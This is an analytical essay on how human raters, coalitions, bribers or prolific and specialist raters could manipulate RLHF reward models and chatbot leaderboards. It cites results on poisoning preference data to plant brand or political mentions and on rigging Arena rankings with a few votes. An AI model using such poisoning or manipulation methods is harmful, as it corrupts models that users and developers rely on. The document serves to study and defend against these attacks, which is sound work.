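An outside organiser can overcome free-riding by paying people. At $50 each, changing the votes of 100 raters in a pool of 10,000 costs $5,000, and changing those of 1,000 in a pool of a million costs $50,000. These sums might be enough if opinion is evenly split. With a 52 to 48 split, the organiser must pay 200 people in the smaller pool or 20,000 in the larger one, which costs $10,000 or $1 million. An organiser who stands to gain from influencing hundreds of millions of users might consider even $1 million cheap.

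Keeping the scheme secret may be harder than paying for it. If each recruit independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 37% with 100 recruits and about 0.004% with 1,000. A larger pool of raters therefore helps the developer even where the share that must be recruited falls, because the organiser still has to trust more people.

Someone who controls many accounts avoids both problems, because there are no partners who could free-ride or report the scheme. The number of raters in the theorems is a count of reports, so a pool of 10,000 accounts offers the protection of 10,000 raters only if a different person controls each one. The danger is probably greater with thumbs-up buttons, where anyone who can open an account can rate, than with paid raters whose employer knows who they are.

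Raters' reports can also move together without a plot. Thousands of users might follow the same online advice about which replies to mark down. Developers also try to make raters agree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. The company favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, gave its raters written instructions, and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where one reply could shift many people's ratings at once.

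*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers a plausible hypothesis to test: working conditions could have a similar effect, because many raters work inside the same managed production systems. Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence for the systematic inconsistency they found, since removing the most inconsistent raters also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

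Common influences of this kind limit the benefit of adding raters. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.01, the average of 10,000 scores varies as much as the average of about 99 independent ones. Common influences also make coalitions harder to detect, because raters who follow the same instructions can produce the same pattern of agreement as raters who have secretly colluded.

### Rules that no group can manipulate

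A developer might look for a rule that is safe from manipulation by groups as well as individuals, which economists call group strategyproof. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, defines the strong form of this property. Any joint misreport that makes one member of a group better off must make another worse off, which gives that other member a reason to refuse. A weaker form rules out only joint misreports that benefit every member.

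A majority vote between two options has the strong property. If polite wins an honest vote, a coalition can make blunt win only if some members who prefer polite vote against it, which leaves them worse off.

Combining several such votes can destroy the property. Suppose three raters hold one vote on whether a model should use bullet points and another on whether it should tell jokes.

| Rater | Value of bullet points | Value of jokes | Both |
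|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If everyone votes honestly, both features lose two to one and every rater gets 0. Neither of the first two raters can gain by lying on their own. But if they trade votes, each supporting the other's favourite feature, both features pass. The two traders gain 1 each and the third rater loses 4.

The Pessimistic Median of Kleine Buening and colleagues is vulnerable to the same trade when it works as a separate majority vote on each feature. If the pool is divided equally among the three types in the table, a coalition drawn equally from the first two needs slightly more than a third of all raters, however large the pool is.

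Bribes are even harder to prevent. Suppose two of three raters would pay $1 for a blunt model, and the third would pay $100 for a polite one. The blunt model wins a majority vote, but the third rater can pay one of the others $10 to switch, and both come out ahead. Hagen describes a condition that James Schummer introduced, called bribe-proofness, under which no such payment can benefit both people. Rules that meet this condition are usually very rigid.

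Hagen shows how rigid rules that prevent coordinated manipulation become when a buyer wants to purchase goods from several suppliers without knowing their costs. If suppliers can exchange both money and goods, the only safe rule is to fix a price in advance and let each supplier sell as much as they like. Suppliers then have no reason to bribe each other, because none of them can affect the price another gets. If suppliers can coordinate but can't make side deals, the buyer has more freedom. Even then, no group strategyproof rule can always buy from the cheapest suppliers, and if suppliers are free to refuse, the buyer may end up with nothing.

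The fixed price works because it separates each supplier's outcome from everyone else's report, but raters who share a model don't have separate outcomes. If one person's ratings can change the model, somebody else may care enough to pay for the change, so few rules are likely to be bribe-proof unless they ignore the ratings. Hagen mentions that an auctioneer can get around the problem by asking participants who their partners are as well as what they want. But this assumes that each participant belongs to one fixed coalition, which is unlikely to be true of raters whom an outsider can recruit at any time.

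### Evidence from rankings and altered data

Public rankings of chatbots provide some evidence of how few votes can matter. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as RLHF does, but uses it to rank whole models. Companies have good reason to care about the ranking. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses it, and Arena's paid evaluations earn $100 million a year at the current rate.

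*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Among 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked only 43rd or 45th. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes in the same data also changed the leader.

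These numbers are far below √57,477 (about 240) because the leading models were almost tied and the researchers could see every vote before choosing which ones to change. A real coalition could not count on either advantage. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. Across their datasets, putting a rival ahead by more than the margin of error also took about 13 times as many targeted changes as just putting it ahead.

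Rankings are much harder to change when the differences between models are clearer. On MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the questions may explain why this ranking is harder to change, since voters have more trouble telling models apart by their answers to casual prompts.

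A coalition can also add votes. Huang and colleagues cite *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a few hundred manipulated votes out of about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. That is fewer than the square root of the total, about 1,300. Careless voters do less damage per vote. In another study Huang and colleagues describe, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

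A ranking exaggerates the effect of a few votes because a tiny difference in scores can change the leader. Training that pushes hard towards higher reward can also exaggerate tiny differences, but otherwise a tiny change in the reward model should have only a small effect.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how altered training data affects model behaviour. It altered 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another, then used them to train 22 language models. The 3% alterations were meant to make models mention particular brands or political topics. In the targeted situations, the rate of such mentions rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and about 82 points in the least resistant. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The effect grew with the share of altered data, and it sometimes spread to situations that the altered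 data didn't cover.

The 3% experiments altered about 5,000 comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset, roughly as many as three or four of its 115 raters would supply if all did equal work. But 3% isn't an estimate of how large a coalition has to be, because the researchers could change the data in ways that ordinary raters can't, and they were trying to plant a specific behaviour rather than shift a general preference.

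There seems to be no public report of raters coordinating to steer a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers publish little about their raters and a successful coalition could look like honest agreement. People who want to influence chatbots may also have easier methods, such as influencing the sources that chatbots consult. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests of how chatbots answered questions about the US election. In 22% of its answers, ChatGPT cited a website that one man had built with AI, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

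## When a few raters carry most of the influence

A single rater can have as much influence as a coalition by supplying as many labels. The number of raters in a pool can therefore be a poor guide to how much influence each one has.

### Counting raters by influence

A rater's influence share, w_i, is the fraction of the total weight that their reports carry. If a developer averages scores and rater i changes theirs by 1, the average moves by w_i. When every label counts equally, the share is the rater's number of labels divided by the total. The effective number of raters is

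n_eff = 1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²)

This equals n if all shares are equal and is smaller otherwise. The shares are squared so that a weighted average of n independent opinions varies as much as a plain average of n_eff of them.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters each supply 4% of the labels, for a total of 80%. Their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. The other 980 raters supply about 0.02% each, and their squared shares add only 0.00004. The effective number of raters, which is 1 divided by the sum of all the squared shares, is about 31. It would still be about 31 if only 95 raters, instead of 980, supplied the remaining 20% of the labels.

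Suppose the pool now chooses between blunt and polite answers. Each rater is equally likely to prefer either, and casts all their labels the same way. Each of the 20 prolific raters can decide the result about 18% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for a light rater and 2.5% for a rater in a pool of 1,000 equals. A coalition can also be smaller. Random variation typically gives one side a lead of about 18% of the labels, and five prolific raters carry enough weight to overcome it. In a pool of 1,000 equals, overcoming the typical lead takes about 32 people.

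The effective number describes the whole pool, but a rater's temptation to lie depends on their own share of the influence. Even with an effective number of 100, one person can hold nearly 10% of the influence if the rest is spread thinly. The rater in the earlier example would pay $20 to move the model across the whole scale. Exaggerating was worth one cent to them in a pool of 1,000 equally influential raters. With a 4% share, the same lie is worth 40 cents, so a one-cent dislike of lying no longer keeps them honest.

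### When label counts follow a power law

When some raters are much more active than others, the number of labels per rater often roughly follows a power law, in which the chance that a rater supplies more than x labels falls as x^(−α). A smaller α means more inequality. With α = 1.5, an eighth as many raters supply more than 400 labels as supply more than 100.

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out how power laws affect averages, using firms instead of raters. If a million equal firms each had growth that varied by 12% a year, their ups and downs would largely cancel out, as economists had often assumed, and the whole economy's growth would vary by only 0.012%. But the sizes of American firms follow a power law with α close to 1, and with α = 1 the economy's growth would vary by about 1.4%, as much as if it had only about 70 equal firms.

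The same steps work for raters. About n·x^(−α) raters supply more than x labels, so the i-th most active rater supplies about

(n/i)^(1/α)

labels, and the most active supplies about n^(1/α). If α is above 1, the average number of labels per rater is finite, so the total grows in proportion to n. The largest share therefore falls as n^(1/α − 1). The squared label counts add up to about

n^(2/α) × (1 + 1/2^(2/α) + 1/3^(2/α) + …)

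If α is below 2, the sum in brackets approaches a fixed number, because only the most active raters contribute much to it. Dividing by the square of the total gives the sum of the squared shares, which falls as n^(2/α − 2), so the effective number of raters grows as n^(2 − 2/α). If α is above 2, the squared counts also have a finite average, and the effective number grows in proportion to n.

Gabaix's theorem doesn't cover α below 1, but the same reasoning applies there. The most active rater's count and the total count both grow as n^(1/α), so the largest share doesn't shrink as the pool grows, and the effective number of raters stays bounded. With α = 0.5, a pool of any size acts like about two raters.

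| α | Effective number grows like | Largest share falls like | Growth in effective number from 1,000 to 100,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n | n^(−2/3) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 22 times |
| 1.2 | n^(1/3) | n^(−1/6) | 5 times |
| 1 | (ln n)² | 1/ln n | 3 times |
| 0.5 | bounded | doesn't fall | none |

With α = 1.5, a thousand raters act like roughly a hundred equally active ones, since 1,000^(2/3) = 100. This formula omits constants that make the typical figure somewhat higher, but still below 200. The most active rater typically supplies 4% or 5% of the labels, and making the pool eight times as large only halves that share. It would take about 90 million raters to reduce it to 0.1%, the share each rater would have in a pool of 1,000 equally active raters.

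Real label counts can't follow a power law indefinitely, because each rater has limited time. Once the busiest raters reach their limit, the effective number of raters grows in proportion to n again. But the problem doesn't require an exact power law. Gabaix points out that other distributions give much the same result if they are unequal enough.

### How many raters can matter at once

However a developer combines the ratings, only a limited number of independent raters can each have much influence. In *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000) define a player's influence as the most that their action can change the expected value of a shared outcome. They set an upper bound on how many players can have more than a given amount of influence, and the bound is the same for every rule for combining the players' actions.

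Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, give a short proof for players who choose independently and evenly between two actions. Take any k raters voting for blunt or polite answers, and measure how much each one's vote changes the chance of a blunt model. Whatever the rule, these k effects add up to at most √k. If each effect is larger than β, then kβ is less than √k, so

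k < 1/β²

Fewer than 100 raters can each change the chance of a blunt model by more than 10 percentage points, whether the pool has a thousand people or a million. The 20 prolific raters in the example above each change it by about 18 points, and the theorem allows only about 30 raters to have effects that large. A majority vote among equals comes close to the limit, so hardly any rule could give more raters the same influence.

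Gradwohl and colleagues also prove a looser limit for uneven probabilities and more than two actions. It requires only that any two raters' reports are independent. If everyone reports the same thing, the limit no longer holds, and all n raters can appear pivotal at once.

These theorems restrict the number of influential raters but don't rule them out. A rule that always obeys one person satisfies the limit easily.

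Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, study one large player facing many small ones whose actions it can observe separately. As the number of small players grows, the game's equilibria approach those of a game in which each small player is negligible. This requires some noise in what the large player observes and a limit on the number of actions it controls. If the large player is a developer, it would meet these conditions by collecting noisy ratings and choosing one shared model from a fixed menu. It would not meet them by choosing a separate model for every user, because the number of choices would then grow with the number of users. The result also does not cover a rater whose share of the influence stays large as others join.

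### Why label counts are only a proxy

Developers can give some raters more influence by trusting them more. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to judge the attention of ordinary users who choose between two replies. One reply comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If people in general prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

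1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A careless user has η = 0 and picks each model half the time. The developer estimates η from each user's record, then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. If a tenth of the labels are kept, each has ten times as much weight.

This filter can misclassify users with unusual taste as careless. If the stronger model also gives longer replies, a careful user who likes short ones may pick the two models equally often and lose all influence. A strategic user could pass the filter by choosing honestly on most subjects and lying only on the one they care about.

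The rating scale can also create unequal influence. If nothing limits the scores or weights that raters can report, one rater can outweigh thousands of others by reporting a large enough number, as in the earlier example of exaggerated dislike of politeness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a subtler case from Anthropic's early work on RLHF. The developers discarded every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest strength of preference, then gave all the others equal weight. A rater who never reported a very weak preference would therefore have had more labels in the data than one who made as many comparisons but sometimes did.

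Labels with the same formal weight can still differ in how much they change the fitted rewards. Statisticians measure this with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. Suppose raters have compared answers A and B K times, and A has won a fraction p of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one more comparison changes the estimated difference in reward by about

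(y − p) / (K · p(1 − p))

where y is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. If A has won 95 of 100 comparisons, another win raises the difference by about 0.01, while a loss lowers it by about 0.2. The surprising label has 19 times the effect. If A had won 9,500 of 10,000, either label would have a hundredth of the effect it has here. A rater gets the most influence per label by contradicting the pool where it has supplied few labels.

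Huang and colleagues used this type of approximation to find the two surprising losses that decided the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Their method estimates each vote's effect, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the change. It can check about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer, though it may miss some rankings that a few votes could change.

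*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence functions to reward models. Its experiments show that they can detect complex biases in raters' labels and help non-experts label more like experts. A developer could also add up the estimated effects of each rater's labels, which would measure that rater's influence better than counting the labels.

A rater's label count overstates their influence when the labels are redundant. A thousand labels that the reward model already predicts confidently will hardly change it. Labels from the same conversation also tend to overlap, and a conversation in Anthropic's project typically contained about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling the data from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 would improve accuracy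 about as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000.

But a label that adds no new information can still add weight to one side. If raters disagree about politeness, a prolific rater's thousandth vote for bluntness reveals nothing new about their taste, yet a pooled reward model still counts it against another rater's vote for politeness. In such disputes, the number of labels a rater gives is a fairly good guide to their influence. It is a poor guide under methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately, such as the Pessimistic Median, because extra labels mainly make the estimate of that rater's preferences more precise.

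### How concentrated ratings are in practice

The split in this example, with 20 raters supplying 80% of the labels, has also occurred in practice. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. The finished HH dataset had 115 raters. If 20 of them still supplied 80% of the comparisons, the effective number of raters was at most about 31, and those 20 supplied an average of 6,800 comparisons each. That average is more than the roughly 5,000 comparisons that Fu and colleagues altered in the same dataset to plant new behaviour in language models. The proportions may have changed, however, because the project kept hiring raters.

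Similar patterns appeared in other datasets of the time. *You Are What You Annotate*, a 2023 paper on modelling individual annotators, plots the number of examples per person in eight datasets of labelled text. In four of them, a small group produced most of the examples.

In more recent preference datasets, labels seem to be spread more evenly across raters. Zhang and colleagues report that the median number of labels per rater is very close to the average in both Community Alignment and PRISM. If a few people had supplied most of the labels, the average would normally be well above the median, as it is for *3D Arena* (2025), a public site where people vote on AI-generated 3D objects.

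| Dataset | Raters | Average labels per rater | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 65 | 67 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 18 | 19 |
| 3D Arena | 8,096 | 15 | 8 |

*3D Arena* reports that only 3.7% of its users cast more than 50 votes, and takes this as evidence of broad engagement instead of dominance by a few "super voters". The published figures don't settle this, because those 300 or so users could have cast anywhere from an eighth to nearly two-thirds of all votes. A power law with α = 1.5 and the same median would give an average of 15 votes per user and put 3.2% of users above 50, which is close to what the site found. If activity followed that law, the 8,096 users would act like several hundred equally active ones. But many less unequal distributions would also fit these few numbers.

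The largest study of this kind, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that didn't change during that period. The most active 1% of the roughly 398,000 voters cast 22% of the votes, which puts the effective number of voters at 73,000 or less. That is less than a fifth of the total, but it could still be very large. The study identified voters by internet address, so it may have counted one person as several voters, or everyone in an office as one.

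Prolific voters can also pull the result in a particular direction without voting strategically. Chen and colleagues compared votes cast in the same month on the same pair of models, and found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely than newer voters to reject both answers. Dropping the most active 1% of voters hardly changed the study's main finding, that voters had become harder to please over time, but it could still change the ranking of models.

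### Are prolific raters easier to watch?

If a few people supply most of the labels, a developer can at least find out who they are. Anthropic identified its 20 most prolific crowdworkers, evaluated their work, invited those it wanted to keep to a shared Slack channel, and corresponded with them by email. It also banned a small number of people for very low-quality data. Paid raters like these have an income to protect, and they leave a long record to examine.

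The record helps only if the developer checks how raters chose between answers. Bai and colleagues judged crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on those choices, so a manipulator who wrote interesting prompts would have passed.

Checking the choices themselves is harder, because honest people often disagree. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If a rater who would otherwise agree at that rate lies about one comparison in ten, agreement falls to about 60%. A researcher would have to relabel about 1,400 of that rater's comparisons to distinguish the drop reliably from chance variation. Checking 20 people this way would take about 28,000 labels, which is expensive but possible. Under the same proportions, the other 95 raters in HH would have supplied only about 360 comparisons each. That is too few for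 this test, so prolific raters are easier to audit.

The risk of losing pay can deter raters from lying if they care only about their own use of the model. The lowest hourly rate for Community Alignment was $28, or $1,120 for a 40-hour week. A rater with a 4% share gains 40 cents from the lie described earlier, so even a one in a thousand chance of losing a week's pay outweighs the gain. But the same lie is worth $40,000 to the earlier rater who also counts the benefit to 100 million users, so losing the job might not deter that person.

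Bribery by an outsider is also easier to keep secret when a few known raters carry most of the influence. In the example pool, 13 of the 20 prolific raters control 52% of the labels. If each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, there is an 88% chance that none of the 13 reports it. With 1,000 raters who each supply the same number of labels, the outsider would need 520 recruits to control 52%, and the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.5%. The outsider would first have to identify the prolific raters, but those raters may know one another if they share a chat channel.

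The case for auditing is weakest for ordinary users, who may be anonymous and have no pay to lose. Cai and Li note that users write their own prompts, so developers can't test them with questions that have known answers or by repeating a comparison. A person who presses the feedback button thousands of times may have as much influence as a prolific employee without ever dealing with the developer.

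## Small specialist pools and rarely rated subjects

A developer can have thousands of equally active raters and still depend on a few of them for one subject. The n that limits manipulation is the number of raters who inform the model about that subject, which can be a thousand times smaller than the whole workforce.

### Three raters per item

Many projects send each comparison to three raters and keep the majority's choice. A rater is then pivotal whenever the other two disagree. If each of the others picks a given answer with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches 50% when opinion is evenly split. The size of the workforce doesn't appear in this formula, because only three raters see each comparison. The table gives the chance that one rater decides an item's label.

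| Raters per item | Others evenly split | Others lean 70–30 | Others lean 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| 5 | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| 9 | 27% | 14% | 0.5% |

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians label each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%. In a two-to-one split, either physician in the majority could have reversed the label by switching sides. On average, a physician could therefore have reversed the label on about 30% of the pairs they labelled (two-thirds of 44.8%).

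If the project's 111 physicians shared the labelling equally, each labelled about 190 pairs and was pivotal on about 57. Those 57 pairs are only 0.8% of the dataset, so a physician who lied about random questions would achieve little. But 57 labels could matter a lot if most of them concerned one treatment.

Raters who care how the trained model behaves may want an answer to win for reasons other than its quality. For example, a surgeon who wants the model to recommend operations more often might vote for the answer that mentions surgery, even if the other answer is better.

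Labels from small panels also depend on who happens to be on them. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will still call it harmless about 41% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues used panels of five and found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so for 11. Majorities that change this easily are probably narrow, and a strategic rater could exploit them, though the study measured inconsistency and offers no evidence of strategic rating.

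### Eight raters in a pool of 10,000

Other people's ratings of similar questions can dilute one rater's influence on an item, but not by much if only a few people rate the subject.

In the linear model described earlier, a comparison directly helps estimate a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. Otherwise the feature cancels out of the difference in reward, and its weight doesn't affect how likely each label is. So if only r raters compare answers that differ in a feature, the developer must estimate its weight from those raters' labels. Other raters help only indirectly, by making the estimates of other features' weights more precise. With equal workloads, each of the r raters has about 1/r of the influence over that feature's weight.

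Suppose a pool of 10,000 raters includes eight hand surgeons, and only they rate answers about hand injuries. Each labels 50 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they recommend early surgery or trying physiotherapy first. If the surgeons honestly choose surgery 40% of the time, the fitted reward is lower for surgery than for physiotherapy, and the model learns to recommend physiotherapy. The table shows what happens if some of them choose surgery every time.

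| Surgeons who always choose surgery | Share of labels for surgery | Reward for surgery minus reward for physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 1 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 55% | +0.20 |

One liar removes three-quarters of the difference, and two reverse it. If all 10,000 raters had labelled such pairs with the same honest preferences, reversing the difference would have taken 1,667 liars.

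Collecting more labels from the same eight surgeons wouldn't reduce any surgeon's share of the labels on hands, and neither would hiring another 90,000 people who never see a question about hands. An unequal workload would make manipulation easier because it would reduce the effective number of raters on this subject. A surgeon who supplied half of the labels could reverse the result alone.

### Every group has to grow

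*Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) extends the main paper's theorem to semi-anonymous rules, which divide participants into groups and treat the groups differently. Participants can misreport their preferences but not their group. In one example, men and women can lie about whom they want to marry, but not about their own sex or traits.

The definition of strategyproofness in the large stays the same, except that it covers only misreports that imitate someone else in the same group. Each type of participant in every group must still have some chance of appearing.

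A training rule that relies only on hand surgeons for questions about hands can meet this definition, because each surgeon's influence fades as the number of surgeons grows. But the theorem holds the distribution fixed while n increases, so every group grows in proportion to the whole pool. If 0.08% of raters are hand surgeons, a pool of 10,000 contains eight. The pool would need 8 million raters to contain 6,400 hand surgeons, roughly the number at which a voter's chance of deciding an evenly split majority vote falls to 1%.

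Developers don't usually expand their pools in this way. If they hire only generalists, the number of hand surgeons stays at eight and the theorem doesn't cover them. Azevedo and Budish mention that one could instead assume a particular growth rate for each group, but a developer would then have to recruit enough specialists to make the assumption true. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of groups, whereas a developer who adds eight new specialists for each new subject can double the pool repeatedly without making any group larger.

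The assumption that people can't misreport their group may be the hardest to satisfy. A manipulator gets the most influence by joining the smallest group, so falsely claiming a rare specialty could help them more than any lie about their preferences. Checking credentials therefore helps prevent manipulation as well as improve ratings.

### How large expert panels are

Much specialist feedback now takes the form of rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Experts write or check the criteria, and an AI judge scores answers against them. A survey of this work, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), gives the panel sizes for three tests of AI models: HealthBench (medical conversations), PRBench and ProfBench (both professional work). For comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the panel behind an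 update to ChatGPT's default model.

| Project | Experts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Testing |
| PRBench | 182 legal and financial professionals | Testing |
| ChatGPT mental health update | over 170 mental health experts | Improving a deployed model |
| ClinAlign | 111 physicians | Training |
| ProfBench | 38 experts | Testing |

Fewer experts rate each subject. According to OpenAI (2026), more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in 30 areas of focus, and their feedback has "directly informed model training". If each physician worked in only one area, there would be an average of about nine per area. The average would be higher if some physicians covered several areas, and lower if the areas were divided further by language or specialty.

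Each item also gets few opinions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The median case had two physicians, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so the outcome depends on how the developer breaks ties. If a criterion counts as met only when both physicians say so, either one can veto it. In a newer version of the test, three or more physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

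Experts who write a test influence a model only if its developer trains it to score better on that test or reuses the test's rubrics as training data. Experts who write rubrics for training influence the model more directly, and they can affect its behavior far beyond the examples they saw.

### How far one rubric can reach

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes a training set of 1,000 prompts, each with its own rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. One expert drafts the prompt and a reference answer, an author writes the rubric, a second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Only a few people therefore decide what counts as a good answer to each prompt, though each rubric applies only to that prompt.

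Lyu and colleagues reused their physicians' work much more widely. They grouped similar criteria from their rubrics and, with physicians, condensed them into 119 general principles. An AI model then selected principles for 16,872 new questions and turned them into rubrics, and no physician wrote the new criteria. The model used about 23 principles per question, so an average principle applied to roughly 3,200 questions. A physician who persuaded colleagues to accept one slanted principle could influence the rubrics for all the questions it applied to.

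*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extreme reuse of expert judgements. The researchers, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned these explanations into a single rubric with four criteria, which supplied part of the reward across 79,000 training examples. They warn that any bias or blind spot in a small group's judgements can spread to the trained model. Results were nearly the same whether the rubric made up 15% or 45% of the reward, so its weight may be a poor guide to its effect.

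A single criterion can have more influence than its share of the rubric suggests. Suppose an author adds a slanted criterion to a rubric with 19 honest ones, so that it controls a twentieth of the score. Bansal and colleagues use GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores in that group:

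advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If eight answers tie on all the honest criteria and four of them also meet the slanted one, the two groups' scores differ by only 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.025, so the four favoured answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. They would get the same advantages if the two groups differed on every criterion. When answers differ in many other ways, the slanted criterion has much less effect.

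### Generalisation can dilute influence or spread it

The linear example gave hand surgery its own feature, unconnected to anything else. A real reward model generalises, so ratings of other injuries also affect its scores for advice about hands. This dilutes each surgeon's influence over their own subject but extends it to other subjects.

To see how much dilution might help, suppose the model's view of hand surgery is a blend that gives weight λ to the eight surgeons and the rest to the whole pool of 10,000. One surgeon's influence over the subject is then

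λ/8 + (1 − λ)/10,000

The surgeon's share of the influence is 12.5% if λ is 1, about 6.3% if λ is 0.5, and about 1.3% if λ is 0.1. Even the smallest of these is 126 times the share that an ordinary member of the pool has on a question that everyone rates.

Adding more raters reduces an honest expert's influence as much as a dishonest one's. In the data of Lyu and colleagues, two physicians who labelled the same pair agreed about 70% of the time, but physicians agreed with the ordinary users who had first labelled these pairs only 60% to 64% of the time. A developer who relied more on ordinary users would be harder for a physician to manipulate, but would presumably also get worse medical advice.

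Pooling subjects may leave a rater's total influence unchanged. Suppose hand injuries account for 0.08% of users' questions, the same as the surgeons' share of the pool. If the model treats the subject separately, each surgeon has 12.5% of the influence over 0.08% of answers. If it pools everything, each has 0.01% of the influence over all answers. The total, influence multiplied by the share of answers affected, is the same either way. But a surgeon who cares only about advice on hands would much prefer to have all that influence over those answers. If hand injuries made up 1% of questions instead, treating the subject separately would give each surgeon 12.5 times as much total influence as pooling would.

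How far a specialist's influence spreads in practice seems to depend on the training method and on what the experts teach. Mehta and colleagues trained a small language model on about 900 of their prompts, using the rubrics as rewards. Its scores rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests it had not trained on. The training prompts were all single messages, yet some of the largest gains came in long conversations. The result comes from one training run, however, and the rubrics mostly taught the general skill of keeping track of many instructions at once, so a preference for early surgery might not spread as far.

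In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers written to satisfy the rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. When they instead trained a model on their own 7,034 physician-checked examples, its score on a hard subset of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. The experiments differed in both data and methods, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

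Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes could also change a feedback-trained model's answers to everyone.

### Are specialists safer raters?

Specialists in a small field can coordinate more easily than strangers in a large pool because they may have trained together or may meet at the same conferences. In the hand surgery example, only two specialists need to agree, so the scheme would be easy to keep secret.

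Specialists may also share professional interests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) explains that physicians helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to follow up with a clinician. Physicians know better than most people when a symptom needs attention, but some also earn money from the visits. This is a reason to seek other opinions, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI's advisers did anything wrong.

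A shared interest can distort a model even if nobody lies. If all eight hand surgeons on a panel sincerely believe in operating early, honest ratings already give them the model they want, so none of them can gain by exaggerating. The developer sees eight experts agree and has no obvious reason to doubt them. Adding more hand surgeons might not help, but asking physiotherapists or patients could.

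However, outsiders can check many specialist answers. If a rater approves the wrong dose of a drug, an outsider can catch the error by consulting the prescribing guidelines, but no such reference exists for a rater's preference for blunt answers. Optometry Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had three independent physicians identify the correct sources for 355 test questions, then checked whether ChatGPT for Clinicians cited them. A developer could use a similar answer key to check its raters.

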